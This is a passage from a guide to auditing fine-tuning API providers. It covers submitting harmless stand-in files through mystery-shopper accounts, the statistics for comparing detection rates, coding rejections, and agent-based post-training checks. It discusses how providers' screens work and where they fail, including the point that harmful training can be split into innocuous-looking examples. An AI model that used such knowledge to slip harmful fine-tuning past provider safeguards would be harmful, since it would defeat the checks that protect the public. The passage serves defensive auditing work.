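Because providers can change their screening without notice, the auditor should divide the test into periods of a few days. Within each period, a business sends a given file to all eight providers, in random order and during its normal working hours. The periods should fall on random dates over several months, so that providers can't guess when the audit has started or finished.

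The businesses should follow a script for everything else, using the same settings, waiting the same time before asking support about a rejection, and asking the same question. They shouldn't edit and resubmit a rejected file, because the aim is to record how the provider handles that file, and repeated attempts would turn the audit into an attack.

### When to stop

The auditor should write the stopping rules before the first upload, since it will be tempting to continue when the results are interesting. The auditor stops using an account after uploading its four files, or earlier if the provider suspends the account or learns that it belongs to the audit. The auditor doesn't replace a suspended account, because the suspension is itself a result and a real customer who came back under another name would be evading a ban.

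Some events should halt the test at every provider. The most serious would be evidence that a stand-in isn't harmless, despite passing the auditor's own training test. If a provider's fine-tuned model answers noticeably more harmful questions than the one trained on the matched control, the auditor should stop using that whole family of stand-ins, delete the models and warn the providers. A police inquiry or a threat against one of the businesses should also halt the test until the auditor has resolved it.

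The auditor may also find that a provider has a serious weakness, such as accepting every stand-in because someone switched off its screen by mistake. The auditor should then tell the senior contact privately, without waiting for the audit to end, and exclude that provider's later results from the main comparison. The MIT researchers also told the companies privately, and waited more than 90 days before publishing their findings.

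### Deleting the models

Every accepted file leaves a fine-tuned model behind. These models should be harmless, but one that insults customers could still embarrass a business that deployed it by accident. Nobody should download the weights or connect a model to a website.

The business should delete the model as soon as the auditor has the evidence it needs:

1. Save the job's status, event log, messages and charges.
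2. If the auditor needs to know whether the provider really released the model, deploy it briefly and ask the agreed test questions.
3. Remove the deployment, which also ends any hourly hosting fee.
4. Delete the final model and every checkpoint.
5. Delete the training and validation files.
6. List the account's remaining models and files, and save the empty list.

The empty list shows only that customers can no longer reach the files, since the provider may keep copies in its backups or logs. After the audit, the auditor can give the senior contact the account names and ask the provider to delete the remaining copies and keep the files out of the training data for its screens. An outsider can't fully verify that the provider has done so, which is another reason to use new families in the next round.

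Before revealing the names of the test businesses, the auditor should ask each provider which accounts it suspected and when. If a provider correctly names 15 of the 20 businesses, its results may reflect how it treats auditors rather than ordinary customers. If it names only one, it probably treated most of them as ordinary customers. A provider could pretend to have suspected nobody, so a short list is weaker evidence than a long, accurate one.

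### What an auditor can infer when a provider adapts

A provider can also change its safeguards after the audit. Computer scientists have studied this problem for models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider an auditor who sends examples to a company's model and sees only its answers. The auditor wants to estimate the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions.

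After the audit, the company may switch to any model h′ that gives the same answers to the auditor's examples. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate, μ̂, stays within a chosen error ε for every such model:

|μ(h′) − μ̂| ≤ ε

Random sampling doesn't guarantee that an estimate will stay accurate if the company later changes its model. A number of examples proportional to 1/ε² is enough to estimate the difference between groups for the current model with an error of about ε. But Yan and Zhang describe a case in which the auditor sees half of one group, and the company then changes its answers for the other half. The difference between the groups can move by as much as 0.5, although every answer in the auditor's records is still correct.

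The same reasoning applies to training files. Suppose M different files exist, the auditor tests B of them, and the provider stops k. If the provider keeps those verdicts but can change all the others, its true detection rate afterwards can lie anywhere from

k / M to (k + M − B) / M

If customers could submit only 200 different files, and the provider stopped 50 of the 100 that the auditor tested, the auditor would estimate a detection rate of 50%, but the later rate across all 200 could be anything from 25% to 75%. With 10,000 possible files and the same test results, it could be anything from 0.5% to 99.5%. Customers can write an almost unlimited number of files, so no realistic audit could guarantee how a completely flexible provider will behave later.

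Real screens are less flexible than that, and an auditor who knows how one works can learn more from each test. Suppose a screen grades files from 1 to 15 for severity and blocks everything at or above a certain grade. There are 16 possible cut-offs, including one where the screen blocks nothing. Each well-chosen file halves the possibilities, so four files are enough to find the cut-off. As long as the provider keeps a single cut-off, moving it will change the verdict on at least one of those files. Yan and Zhang use this kind of knowledge to design audits that need fewer examples. But an outsider rarely knows how a commercial screen works, and a screen built on a language model may not have a single cut-off.

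Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room for manipulation remains after an audit of a given size. The company can increase the difference between the two groups by at least

max{(N − B) / s, 0}

B is the number of people whose decisions the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the difference. If two groups each have 500 loan applicants and 250 approvals, the company could approve the 250 rejected applicants in one group and reject the 250 approved ones in the other, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 100 of these decisions, the company can still create a difference in approval rates of (500 − 100) / 500, or 80 percentage points. If the auditor checks 300, the company can still create a difference of 40 points.

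These figures are for a company that can change any decision the auditor hasn't checked. When Verma and colleagues simulated companies with ordinary statistical models and neural networks, the companies manipulated less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced manipulation further but didn't eliminate it. Verma and colleagues also summarise later research in which an auditor's private knowledge limited manipulation under some conditions, while knowledge the company also had did not. This supports keeping the files and dates secret, even when the provider has agreed to the general framework.

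All of these results assume that the provider keeps giving the same answers to the auditor's examples. A provider that recognises the auditor's account doesn't have to do that. It can reject a file from the auditor and accept the same file from everyone else. Mystery-shopper accounts make this harder because the provider doesn't know which accounts belong to the auditor.

Mystery-shopper accounts can also help detect whether safeguards change after the audit. A provider that doesn't know when the audit ends can't safely relax its checks afterward. The auditor can hold back a few businesses and file families and use them on a random date in the following year. If the provider stopped 70% of the stand-ins in the main test but only 30% in the follow-up, its safeguards have probably become weaker, provided that the new families are about as hard to detect. Other providers' results help to check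 whether they are, because harder files should lower everyone's detection rate.

A fall of that size wouldn't prove that the provider tried to cheat. It may have loosened its screen because too many customers complained about rejections, or replaced it with a new one that happens to be worse at these subjects. The auditor can report that the detection rate fell, but would need the provider's records to find out why.

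## How many tests to run and how to compare the results

If one provider stops 18 of 20 stand-ins and another stops 12, the difference may come from their safeguards, from the particular 20 files, or from a fault in the week the auditor sent them. How well the auditor can tell these causes apart depends on the number of files, the number of repeats and the order of the jobs.

A hypothetical audit covers ten providers, A to J, and uses 20 stand-ins and 20 matched controls. The auditor submits each file to each provider three times, which makes 10 × 40 × 3 = 1,200 jobs.

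Twenty small businesses each open an account with every provider and send it six files. Each provider receives each file from three different businesses, so no account has to upload the same file twice. However, a provider may notice that three customers have uploaded the same text, or may store its first verdict and reuse it. Rewording the copies would avoid this, but then the auditor would no longer be repeating the same test.

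### What 1,200 jobs cost

Providers charge for training by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. Google Cloud, for example, multiplies the number of tokens in the file by the number of passes through it. Three passes through a file of 100 lines with 150 tokens each come to 45,000 tokens. The table shows what that would cost at the November 2026 prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and on the pricing pages of Fireworks and Together AI.

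| Service and base model | Price of training | Cost of one job |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, gpt-oss-20b | $0.396 per million tokens | $0.02 |
| Thinking Machines, Kimi K3.1 Pro | $32.00 per million tokens | $1.44 |
| Fireworks, Qwen 3.6 35B | $2.14 per million tokens | $0.10 |
| Fireworks, Kimi K3 | $32.55 per million tokens | $1.46 |
| Together AI, most models | $4.00 minimum per job | $4.00 |

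Training 1,200 small models would cost only $4,800, even if every provider charged $4 a job. Running test questions on each finished model for half an hour could add another $4,800, since Fireworks charges $8 an hour for one H100, a common AI chip. Some services charge more. AWS lists $23.50 an hour for running a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, though that model is old.

The auditor also has to shut models down promptly, because Microsoft charges for a deployed model by the hour whether or not anyone uses it. At $8 an hour, one forgotten model would cost $5,760 in 30 days, more than all the training.

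Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 per job for closed models. At that price, the 1,200 jobs would cost about $60,000. A reasonable budget for provider charges is therefore $10,000 to $60,000, and the auditor can narrow this range by first running one job at each provider. The budget doesn't include the cost of staff or the participating businesses.

### Why submit the same file three times

A provider may give different verdicts on the same fine-tuning job. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer described retraining GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same seed and settings. The earlier model had passed OpenAI's safety check, but the new one failed. The dataset contained questions about analysing data and plans for answering them, so a deliberate block seems unlikely. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from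 happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* similarly complained that OpenAI had accepted a dataset and then rejected it a month later.

Other customers reported that the check itself had broken down. Several people in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* got the same error within a few days of one another, one of whom had had no trouble the week before. In *Fine-tuning jobs failing with "internal error"*, a customer reran a job that had worked two days earlier, and it failed partway through. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer saw three failures on two base models and linked them to a similar fault in February 2026 that had affected several customers and then gone away.

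Outsiders can't check these anecdotes, customers whose jobs ran smoothly had no reason to post, and the threads don't show how often verdicts change at OpenAI, let alone at other providers. An auditor would need to submit each file more than once to measure that.

The auditor needs a rule for combining the verdicts from three submissions into one, and a technical error doesn't count as a verdict. The invented audit counts a file as stopped if the provider stopped it at least twice. The auditor should also publish how many files each provider stopped three times, twice, once and never, because a provider that stops every file two times out of three would otherwise look perfect.

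Repeats also let the auditor compare each provider with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure the difference chance alone produces. The auditor would compare a provider's first and third rounds. If Provider C changed its verdict on six files between those rounds, a difference of six files between C and another provider would mean little. The direction of the changes also matters. If C stopped eight files in the first two rounds and accepted all eight in the third, with no changes the other way, it probably loosened its screen.

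### Random order over twelve weeks

An auditor who tests Provider A in March and Provider B in April can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the providers or from a change between the months. The same problem arises if the auditor sends all the stand-ins before all the controls.

The invented audit therefore runs for twelve weeks. A computer shuffles the 120 planned submissions (40 files, three times each) and assigns ten to each week, keeping repeats of the same file at least two weeks apart. Each submission goes to all ten providers within a few days, in a new random order. Every provider receives ten jobs a week, about five of them stand-ins. A fault that lasted a week would affect about five of a provider's 60 stand-in jobs. If the auditor sent all 60 in one week, the same fault could ruin the provider's whole result.

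*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) uses a hiring experiment that also spread its tests over time, sending about 84,000 fictitious job applications to large US employers in five waves. The researchers aimed for 25 vacancies per employer in each wave, but only 72 employers were included in all five, partly because of the pandemic and technical interruptions. A fine-tuning auditor should expect gaps too and leave two spare weeks at the end.

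### How precise one provider's rate is

After combining the repeats, the auditor finds that Provider A stopped 18 of the 20 stand-ins (90%) and Provider B stopped 12 (60%). A different 20 files of the same kind would probably have given somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval is a range that expresses this uncertainty. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges calculated this way should contain the true rate.

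The usual textbook formula works badly with so few files. For Provider A, it gives a range of 77% to 103%. For a provider that stopped all 20, it gives a range of zero width, as if the auditor could be certain that the provider would stop every similar file. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated sets of results for which they knew the true rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

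[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of files, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives 70% to 97% for Provider A and 39% to 78% for Provider B.

Even if a provider accepts none of the 20 stand-ins, its true acceptance rate could be close to 14%, since a provider with that rate would reject 20 files in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to submit about 300 files and have none accepted.

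The false rejection rate is just as uncertain. A provider that rejects one of 20 controls has an observed rate of 5%, with an interval of 1% to 24%. If the provider handles 10,000 legitimate jobs a year and those jobs resemble the controls, it could be rejecting about 90 to 2,400 of them. Twenty controls are enough to identify a provider that rejects nearly everything, but not to determine whether a business should expect a false rejection once in a hundred jobs or once in five.

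### Comparing two providers

The intervals for A and B overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the providers differ. The auditor needs a test of the difference itself.

Fisher's exact test is a common choice for small samples. Provider A accepted two files and provider B accepted eight. If those ten acceptances had fallen at random among the 40 results, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.065, which is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this difference is just short of significant.

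Fisher's test treats the results as if A and B had received different files, which wastes information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions, which removes some of the uncertainty if both tend to do poorly on the same ones. The auditor can likewise compare A's and B's results file by file.

In the exact paired test, also known as McNemar's test, only the files on which the providers disagree count. If A and B were equally strict, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A's lead of six files could come from several patterns:

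| Files only A stopped | Files only B stopped | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |

For six disagreements that all favour A, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. The factor of two is there because six in B's favour would have been just as surprising. In this pattern, B also accepted both files that A accepted, and because of this overlap, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 36%. When the disagreements split seven to one, the providers' verdicts are almost unrelated, so pairing gains almost nothing.

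The same totals, 18 and 12, can therefore give a p-value of 0.031, 0.065 or 0.070, depending on the test and the pattern. An auditor who ran both tests and reported the smaller p-value would too often report a difference where none exists. The paired test suits this design better, and the auditor should commit to it before seeing any results.

The auditor can also calculate beforehand how many files a comparison needs. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. For true detection rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of independent files per provider is about

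n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 90% and 60% requires an n of about 32. Fisher's test is more conservative and needs about 38, while the paired test may need fewer if the providers tend to fail on the same files. With 20 files, the same formula gives a power of about 60%, so the hypothetical audit would miss a difference this large about four times in ten.

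Detecting smaller differences takes many more files. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200 per provider, and a false rejection rate of 5% from one of 15% takes about 140. A first audit can probably separate strict providers from lax ones but not rank the strict ones.

### What the repeats are worth

The invented audit sends each provider 60 stand-in jobs, but it would be a mistake to put n = 60 into these formulas. Three submissions of one file resemble each other, so the second and third add less information than new files would. The effective number of independent submissions is

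n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here N is the total number of submissions, m is the number per file, and ρ is the within-file correlation. If ρ is 1, a provider always gives the same verdict on the same file. If ρ is 0, a repeat submission is as informative as a new file. With 60 submissions, three per file, and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 60 / 2.6, or about 23.

If Provider A stopped 54 of the 60 submissions, an auditor who treated them all as independent would report an interval of 80% to 95%. With an effective number of 23 independent submissions, the interval is 72% to 97%, only slightly narrower than the 70% to 97% from one verdict on each of 20 files.

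This mistake is common in tests of language models. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error (a measure of uncertainty) was three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that scores from testing one model twice can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. Treating the 60 submissions as independent would make the audit's standard error about 38% too small.

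The auditor won't know the correlation in advance, but a pilot with a few files could roughly estimate it. It is probably higher for data screens than for post-training checks. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, the correlation is one third. At that level, 60 submissions would give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

Researchers disagree about how to calculate intervals from such data. Miller adjusts the standard error for groups of related questions, while *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, keeping all versions of each one together. Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjusted formula gives unreliable intervals when there is little data, and that resampling does badly in small samples even when the questions are unrelated. With only 20 files, the safest simple method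 is to combine the verdicts on each file into one and calculate a Wilson interval with n = 20. This loses very little precision if the verdicts on the same file are highly correlated.

Files from the same family can also be correlated, because the auditor wrote them to one specification. If the 20 stand-ins came from four families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, they would provide about as much information as nine independent files. In the invented audit, each pair comes from its own family.

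An auditor who can write more files should usually do that instead of submitting the same files repeatedly. The same 1,200 jobs would cover 50 pairs at each provider, with five of the pairs submitted three times and the rest once. That is enough to detect a difference between 90% and 60%, and the five repeated pairs would still reveal a provider whose verdicts often change. However, reviewers would have to check another 30 pairs.

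### Ten providers make 45 pairs

Ten providers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs to compare. If all ten were equally strict, and the test for each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would expect two or three false differences.

Chance alone can also produce a large gap between the best and worst results. If every provider had a true detection rate of 75% and all the verdicts were independent, the highest and lowest of the ten scores would typically differ by about six files out of 20, which is as large as the gap between A and B. An auditor who picked the two extremes after seeing the results and tested only that pair would often report a difference that didn't exist.

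Holm's method corrects for this. The auditor sorts the 45 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. If it is below that threshold, the auditor compares the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. The method keeps the chance of reporting even one false difference at 5% or less.

A's lead over B, with p = 0.031 at best, falls far short of significance after the correction. Even if every disagreement favoured A, the smallest p-value would pass only if A and the other provider disagreed on at least 11 files. Since A stopped 18 files, the other provider could have stopped at most seven. The auditor can make the correction less strict by naming fewer comparisons in advance. Comparing only the four largest providers gives six pairs, which lowers the number of one-sided disagreements needed from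 11 to eight.

### Bands instead of ranks

Ranking ten providers from first to tenth requires the auditor to judge which is better in all 45 pairs, and the evidence for most of those judgments would be weak. Sorting providers into a few bands lets the auditor leave close pairs undecided.

Kline and colleagues developed a method for grading employers this way. For each pair of employers, they assign a reward for the right order, a larger penalty for the wrong order, and zero for a tie. If the penalty is four times the reward, ordering a pair is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 80%. They then choose the grades that score best across all pairs without contradicting one another.

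As a rough example, if we assume every detection rate was equally likely before the test, and A stopped 18 files while B stopped 12, the probability that A is really stricter is about 98%. They would probably go in different bands. The probability that A is stricter than a provider that stopped 17 files is only 67%, so those two would probably share a band. A simple ranking would put A ahead in both cases.

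A's lead over B is large enough to put them in separate bands but not to pass Holm's method, because the two methods control different errors. Holm's method limits the chance of any false claim, while bands allow a small share of pairs to be in the wrong order. The auditor could use bands for the main table and write "Provider A is stricter than Provider B" only if that comparison passes Holm's method. Since the table names companies, a threshold of 90% or 95% may be easier to defend than 80%.

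An audit will probably sort providers into only a few bands. The hiring experiment sent up to 1,000 applications to each employer, yet Kline and colleagues' preferred grading sorted 97 employers into only four grades, with an expected 5.2% of pairs in the wrong order. An audit of ten providers with 20 stand-ins each might support two or three bands.

Two providers in adjacent bands may hardly differ, so the auditor should print each provider's rate and interval beside its band, as Kline and colleagues do for employers. Providers in the same band may also differ in strictness. If two providers each stopped 15 of 20 stand-ins, the true difference between them could still be roughly 27 percentage points in either direction. To claim that they are about equal, the auditor must define "about equal" beforehand, for example as within 15 points, and test enough files to rule out larger differences.

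### What to fix in a public plan

Publishing the plan before the first upload, known as preregistration, lets readers check that the auditor didn't choose the analysis to suit the results. For the invented audit, the plan could read:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Main question | How do detection rates for new business accounts compare? |
| Providers and base models | A named list, with a replacement for each base model |
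| Size | 20 stand-ins and 20 controls, each from its own family, submitted three times |
| Verdict on a file | Stopped if the provider stops it at least twice |
| Intervals | Wilson, 95%, one verdict per file |
| Comparison of two providers | Exact paired test, two-sided |
| Correction | Holm's method across all 45 pairs |
| Bands | The grading method, the threshold and the starting assumptions |
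| Lost jobs | When to rerun a job, and how many verdicts a file needs |
| End of testing | After twelve weeks and two spare weeks, whatever the results |

The plan should also give the calculated power, so that readers know the audit could easily miss a difference between 90% and 60%. Otherwise a provider could present "no significant difference" as proof that it was as strict as its competitors.

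The fixed end date prevents the auditor from stopping when the results look good. If an auditor tests a comparison halfway through and again at the end, and counts a difference as real if either test gives p below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 8%, and each additional interim test raises it further.

The audit plan should name replacement models because providers withdraw base models at short notice. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on one day in June 2026, including Llama 3.3 70B. If a provider withdraws a model during the twelve weeks, the auditor should switch to the planned replacement and report the two sets of results separately.

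The files, accounts, dates and random order have to stay secret until the audit ends. The auditor can put them in a sealed appendix and publish its hash with the plan, then release the order and dates after the audit so that others can check that they were followed. The auditor should publish a dated note explaining any change to the plan or, if the note would reveal a secret detail, add it to the sealed appendix. The auditor can also report patterns it hadn't planned to look for, such as a provider stopping more files at weekends, but should label them as ideas to test in the next audit.

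## Recording and publishing acceptances and rejections

The hypothetical audit counts a file as stopped if the provider stops it at least twice in three tries. This rule only works if readers agree on what counts as a stop. A job can fail because the provider found harmful content, because its servers broke down, or for an unexplained reason, and the customer may see "failed" each time. The auditor needs to record every job and distinguish between these kinds of failure.

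### One record for every job

| Field | What the auditor enters |
|---|---|
| Provider | Company, service and region |
| Model | Exact version of the base model, such as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 |
| Date | Time of upload, always in the same time zone |
| File family | A code that doesn't reveal whether the file is a stand-in or a control |
| Last check reached | Customer screening, data screen, post-training check or monitoring, and whether the provider completed it |
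| Outcome | One of six codes |
| Stated reason | The provider's message, copied in full |
| Delay | Time spent at each stage |
| Charge | The amount on the invoice |
| Account action | A warning, a suspension, lost access or none |
| Appeal | The date, the reply, and whether the provider changed its verdict |

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while the organisations that receive the reports wanted detail. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model's version, how the customer accessed it, and the customer's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

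An auditor can collect more detail with little extra work, because software can fill in most of the fields. Each event in OpenAI's job log, for example, includes a time, a severity level and a message. People are needed mainly to choose the outcome code, and two should do so separately, without knowing which files are stand-ins. Otherwise they might code an ambiguous failure as a rejection for a stand-in but as a technical fault for a control, which would make the provider look more accurate than it is.

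### Six outcomes

| Code | When to use it | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The provider released the model, and it answers a test question | Not stopped |
| Policy rejection | The provider completed a check and objected to the content of the file or the model's answers | Stopped |
| Manual review | The provider confirms that a person is examining the job | Undecided until the review ends; stopped if it lasts more than 30 days |
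| Silent restriction | The job appears to succeed, but the provider has removed data or limited the model without telling the customer | Reported separately |
| Technical failure | A format error, an outage or a broken check ended the job | No verdict; the auditor reruns the job |
| Unexplained failure | The job failed and the provider gave no usable reason | Counted both ways |

The auditor can't assign these codes by searching the messages for keywords. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a customer posted an error containing the word "hate", but OpenAI's evaluation for that category had failed to run and hadn't found any hate. A customer in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* complained that OpenAI's logs didn't distinguish timeouts from real violations. Ah Kun (2025) described a Microsoft job that failed straight after a log entry for completed preprocessing,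 with no reason given. That job would get the "unexplained failure" code.

Some messages give several kinds of reasons. Hassan K (2025) posted one from Microsoft about a set of engineering pictures. Microsoft had skipped 889 examples as not being images, 35 as too large, 131 for containing captchas (puzzles websites use to keep out bots), six for containing faces and one for containing people. Its limit was 200 skipped examples. The 924 format errors exceed that limit on their own, while the content rules account for only 138 skips. The right code is therefore technical failure, even though the customer disputed the errors and the message also lists policy reasons.

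**Silent restrictions** are the hardest to notice, because a provider that removed lines from a text file without a notice would appear to have accepted the whole file. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company leaves out pictures of people, faces, children and captchas and trains on the rest of the file. It does tell the customer, as the thread *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* shows. Someone who uploaded fictional manga drawings got a notice that OpenAI had skipped 13 examples.

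If a provider charges by the token, the auditor can use the invoice to detect missing lines. A bill for 30,000 tokens instead of the expected 45,000 suggests that the provider left out a third of the file. The auditor can also question the finished model. If the model trained on a control can explain how to dust the fictional Pellan clock, but the one trained on the matching stand-in can't explain how to wind it, the provider has probably removed data or is filtering the model's answers.

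**Manual review** is easy to confuse with a backlog, so the auditor should use the code only when the provider confirms a review. In April 2026, a customer in *Is the fine tuning servers down again?* complained that jobs that used to start within three to five minutes were taking days, and OpenAI later fixed the fault. OpenAI (2025) reported on its status page that a fault in the final step of fine-tuning delayed new jobs in September 2025. Delays are still worth comparing, because if a provider's stand-ins take two days and the controls sent that same week take an hour, something about the stand-ins is probably causing the wait.

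A provider may also block an account for reasons unrelated to any file. When Kokes (2026) couldn't deploy GPT-4.1, a Microsoft moderator explained that an automated fraud check had restricted the deployment at the subscription level. If this happened to one of the audit's businesses, the auditor would record an account action and no verdict on the file.

### Four sample records

The job in the last column is real and comes from *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The other three are invented, with reasons based on messages in Microsoft's and OpenAI's documentation.

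| Field | Microsoft rejects a file | Microsoft rejects a model | OpenAI rejects a model | OpenAI's check breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Date | Week 2 | Week 5 | Week 5 | February 2026 |
| File family | F07 | F11 | F11 | None (a customer's own file) |
| Last check reached | Data screen, completed | Post-training check, completed | Post-training check, completed | Post-training check, not completed |
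| Outcome | Policy rejection | Policy rejection | Policy rejection | Technical failure |
| Stated reason | Data failed for hate and violence | Model above the acceptable threshold for violence | Model below the pass threshold for hate | Internal error in one evaluation, after three attempts |
| Delay | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours | At least 88 minutes, 41 of them after training |
| Charge | $0 | $0 | $0 | Unknown |
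| Account action | None | None | Warning email | None mentioned |
| Appeal | None | Support upheld the verdict after 6 days | No reply after 14 days | Customer asked on the forum |

At OpenAI, the auditor can find the failed categories in log events of the type "moderation_checks". Microsoft logs only whether the customer may deploy the model, so the auditor has to save the message when it arrives.

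A job's status doesn't reliably show the last check it reached. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives an example in which the status is "validating files" during 10 minutes of checks on the dataset's validity and another 20 minutes of safety checks on the data. The status is then "running" during four hours of training and the 30-minute safety evaluation that follows. In another example, training breaks down, but the job still ends as "succeeded" because OpenAI falls back on an earlier checkpoint. An auditor of supervised fine-tuning should be prepared for similar ambiguities.

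When a check breaks, the auditor also has to find out what happened to the model. The customer in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* noticed that OpenAI had created the model before the evaluation began and asked whether it was usable, but nobody answered. An auditor could test this by sending one harmless question to the model and to each checkpoint. If any replied, the provider would have released a model it never finished checking. This would be more serious than a missed stand-in, because any file might get through during an outage, and the auditor should tell the provider's senior contact immediately.

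### Why an accepted file may still be stopped

Suppose a provider's data screen lets a stand-in through, but the provider tests the finished model and refuses to release it. An auditor who recorded only the upload would count this as a miss, although no customer could use the model.

The auditor should therefore calculate a rate for each check and another for the whole service. In this invented example, Provider K receives 100 stand-ins that teach a model to insult people, and 100 matched controls:

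| Check | Stand-ins reaching it | Stopped | Detection rate | Controls reaching it | Stopped | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screen | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Post-training check | 60 | 30 | 50% | 97 | 2 | 2% |
| Monitoring of use | 30 | 6 | 20% | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole service | 100 | 76 | 76% | 100 | 5 | 5% |

If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the detection rates of the three checks, the rate for the whole service is

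D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.76

None of Provider K's checks stops more than half of the files it receives, but together they stop about three quarters. Monitoring works only after the customer has started using the model, so the auditor should also report the 70% of files that Provider K stopped before release. If customers can download the model, Provider K can't monitor how they use it, and the total stays at 70%.

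The rate for a later check depends on which files the earlier checks let through. Suppose Provider L has no data screen, and its post-training check stops 65 of the same 100 stand-ins. That rate is higher than the 50% for Provider K's post-training check, but K's data screen had already removed 40 files, perhaps the most obvious ones. If K's post-training check would have caught 35 of those as well, it would also have stopped 65 of 100, and the two checks would be equally good. The auditor can compare whole services fairly, but should be careful about comparing later checks.

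A rate for the whole service also makes sense only for files that should trigger both the data screen and the post-training check. For stand-ins that barely change the model, the auditor should report only the data screen's rate.

Technical failures don't belong in any of these rates, but some unexplained failures may be rejections. If a provider stopped 60 of 100 stand-ins, accepted 30 and gave no reason for ten failures, the auditor can report a detection rate of 60% to 70%. The controls help narrow this range. If ten stand-ins but no controls failed without explanation, most of those failures were probably rejections.

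### What a post-training check can catch

There are few results to compare with a 50% detection rate for a post-training check, so it is hard to tell whether that rate is poor. The best available comparison is the auditing agent from Egler and colleagues, who ran more than 1,400 audits on their eight harmful and five harmless models.

The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, investigated each job and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider using it would choose a cut-off and block every job that scored at or above it. A cut-off of 9 gave the best result, a 56.2% detection rate with 1% false alarms, and caught each of the eight harmful models at least some of the time.

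The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks. When Egler and colleagues removed the agent's tool for running code, the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell to 4.2%. At 5% false alarms, the rates with and without the tool were almost the same, at 60.1% and 59.5%, so losing the tool probably didn't cause most of the fall at 1%. With so few audits of harmless models, a few high scores among them can raise the cut-off enough to eliminate most of the detections.

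Egler and colleagues had the agent audit each job ten times, using only the training file and conversations with the model before and after training. Another agent then read the ten reports and investigated further. Combining audits this way caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same tools.

The cost of such a check is unlikely to deter providers. A single audit with those two tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the experiment cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would cost more, but probably much less than the training.

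False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If ten of a provider's 10,000 jobs in a year were harmful, a check with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag about six harmful jobs and 100 harmless ones. Rejecting all of them would be unfair to most of the customers, but a member of staff could review them all at a rate of about two a week. An auditor therefore has good reason to record manual review separately, since it may be the most sensible response to an uncertain result.

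Some of the false alarms in the experiment were also partly justified. A model trained on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. If a provider blocked such a model, the auditor would record a false rejection, but the provider could reply that the training had made the model less safe. The auditor's own training test, which also covers the controls, can help settle the dispute.

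An agent that reads the whole file and questions the model also has an advantage over a simple data screen that judges each example separately. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that harmful training can consist of examples that each look harmless, which fundamentally limits such screens.

### Ordinary files that providers reject

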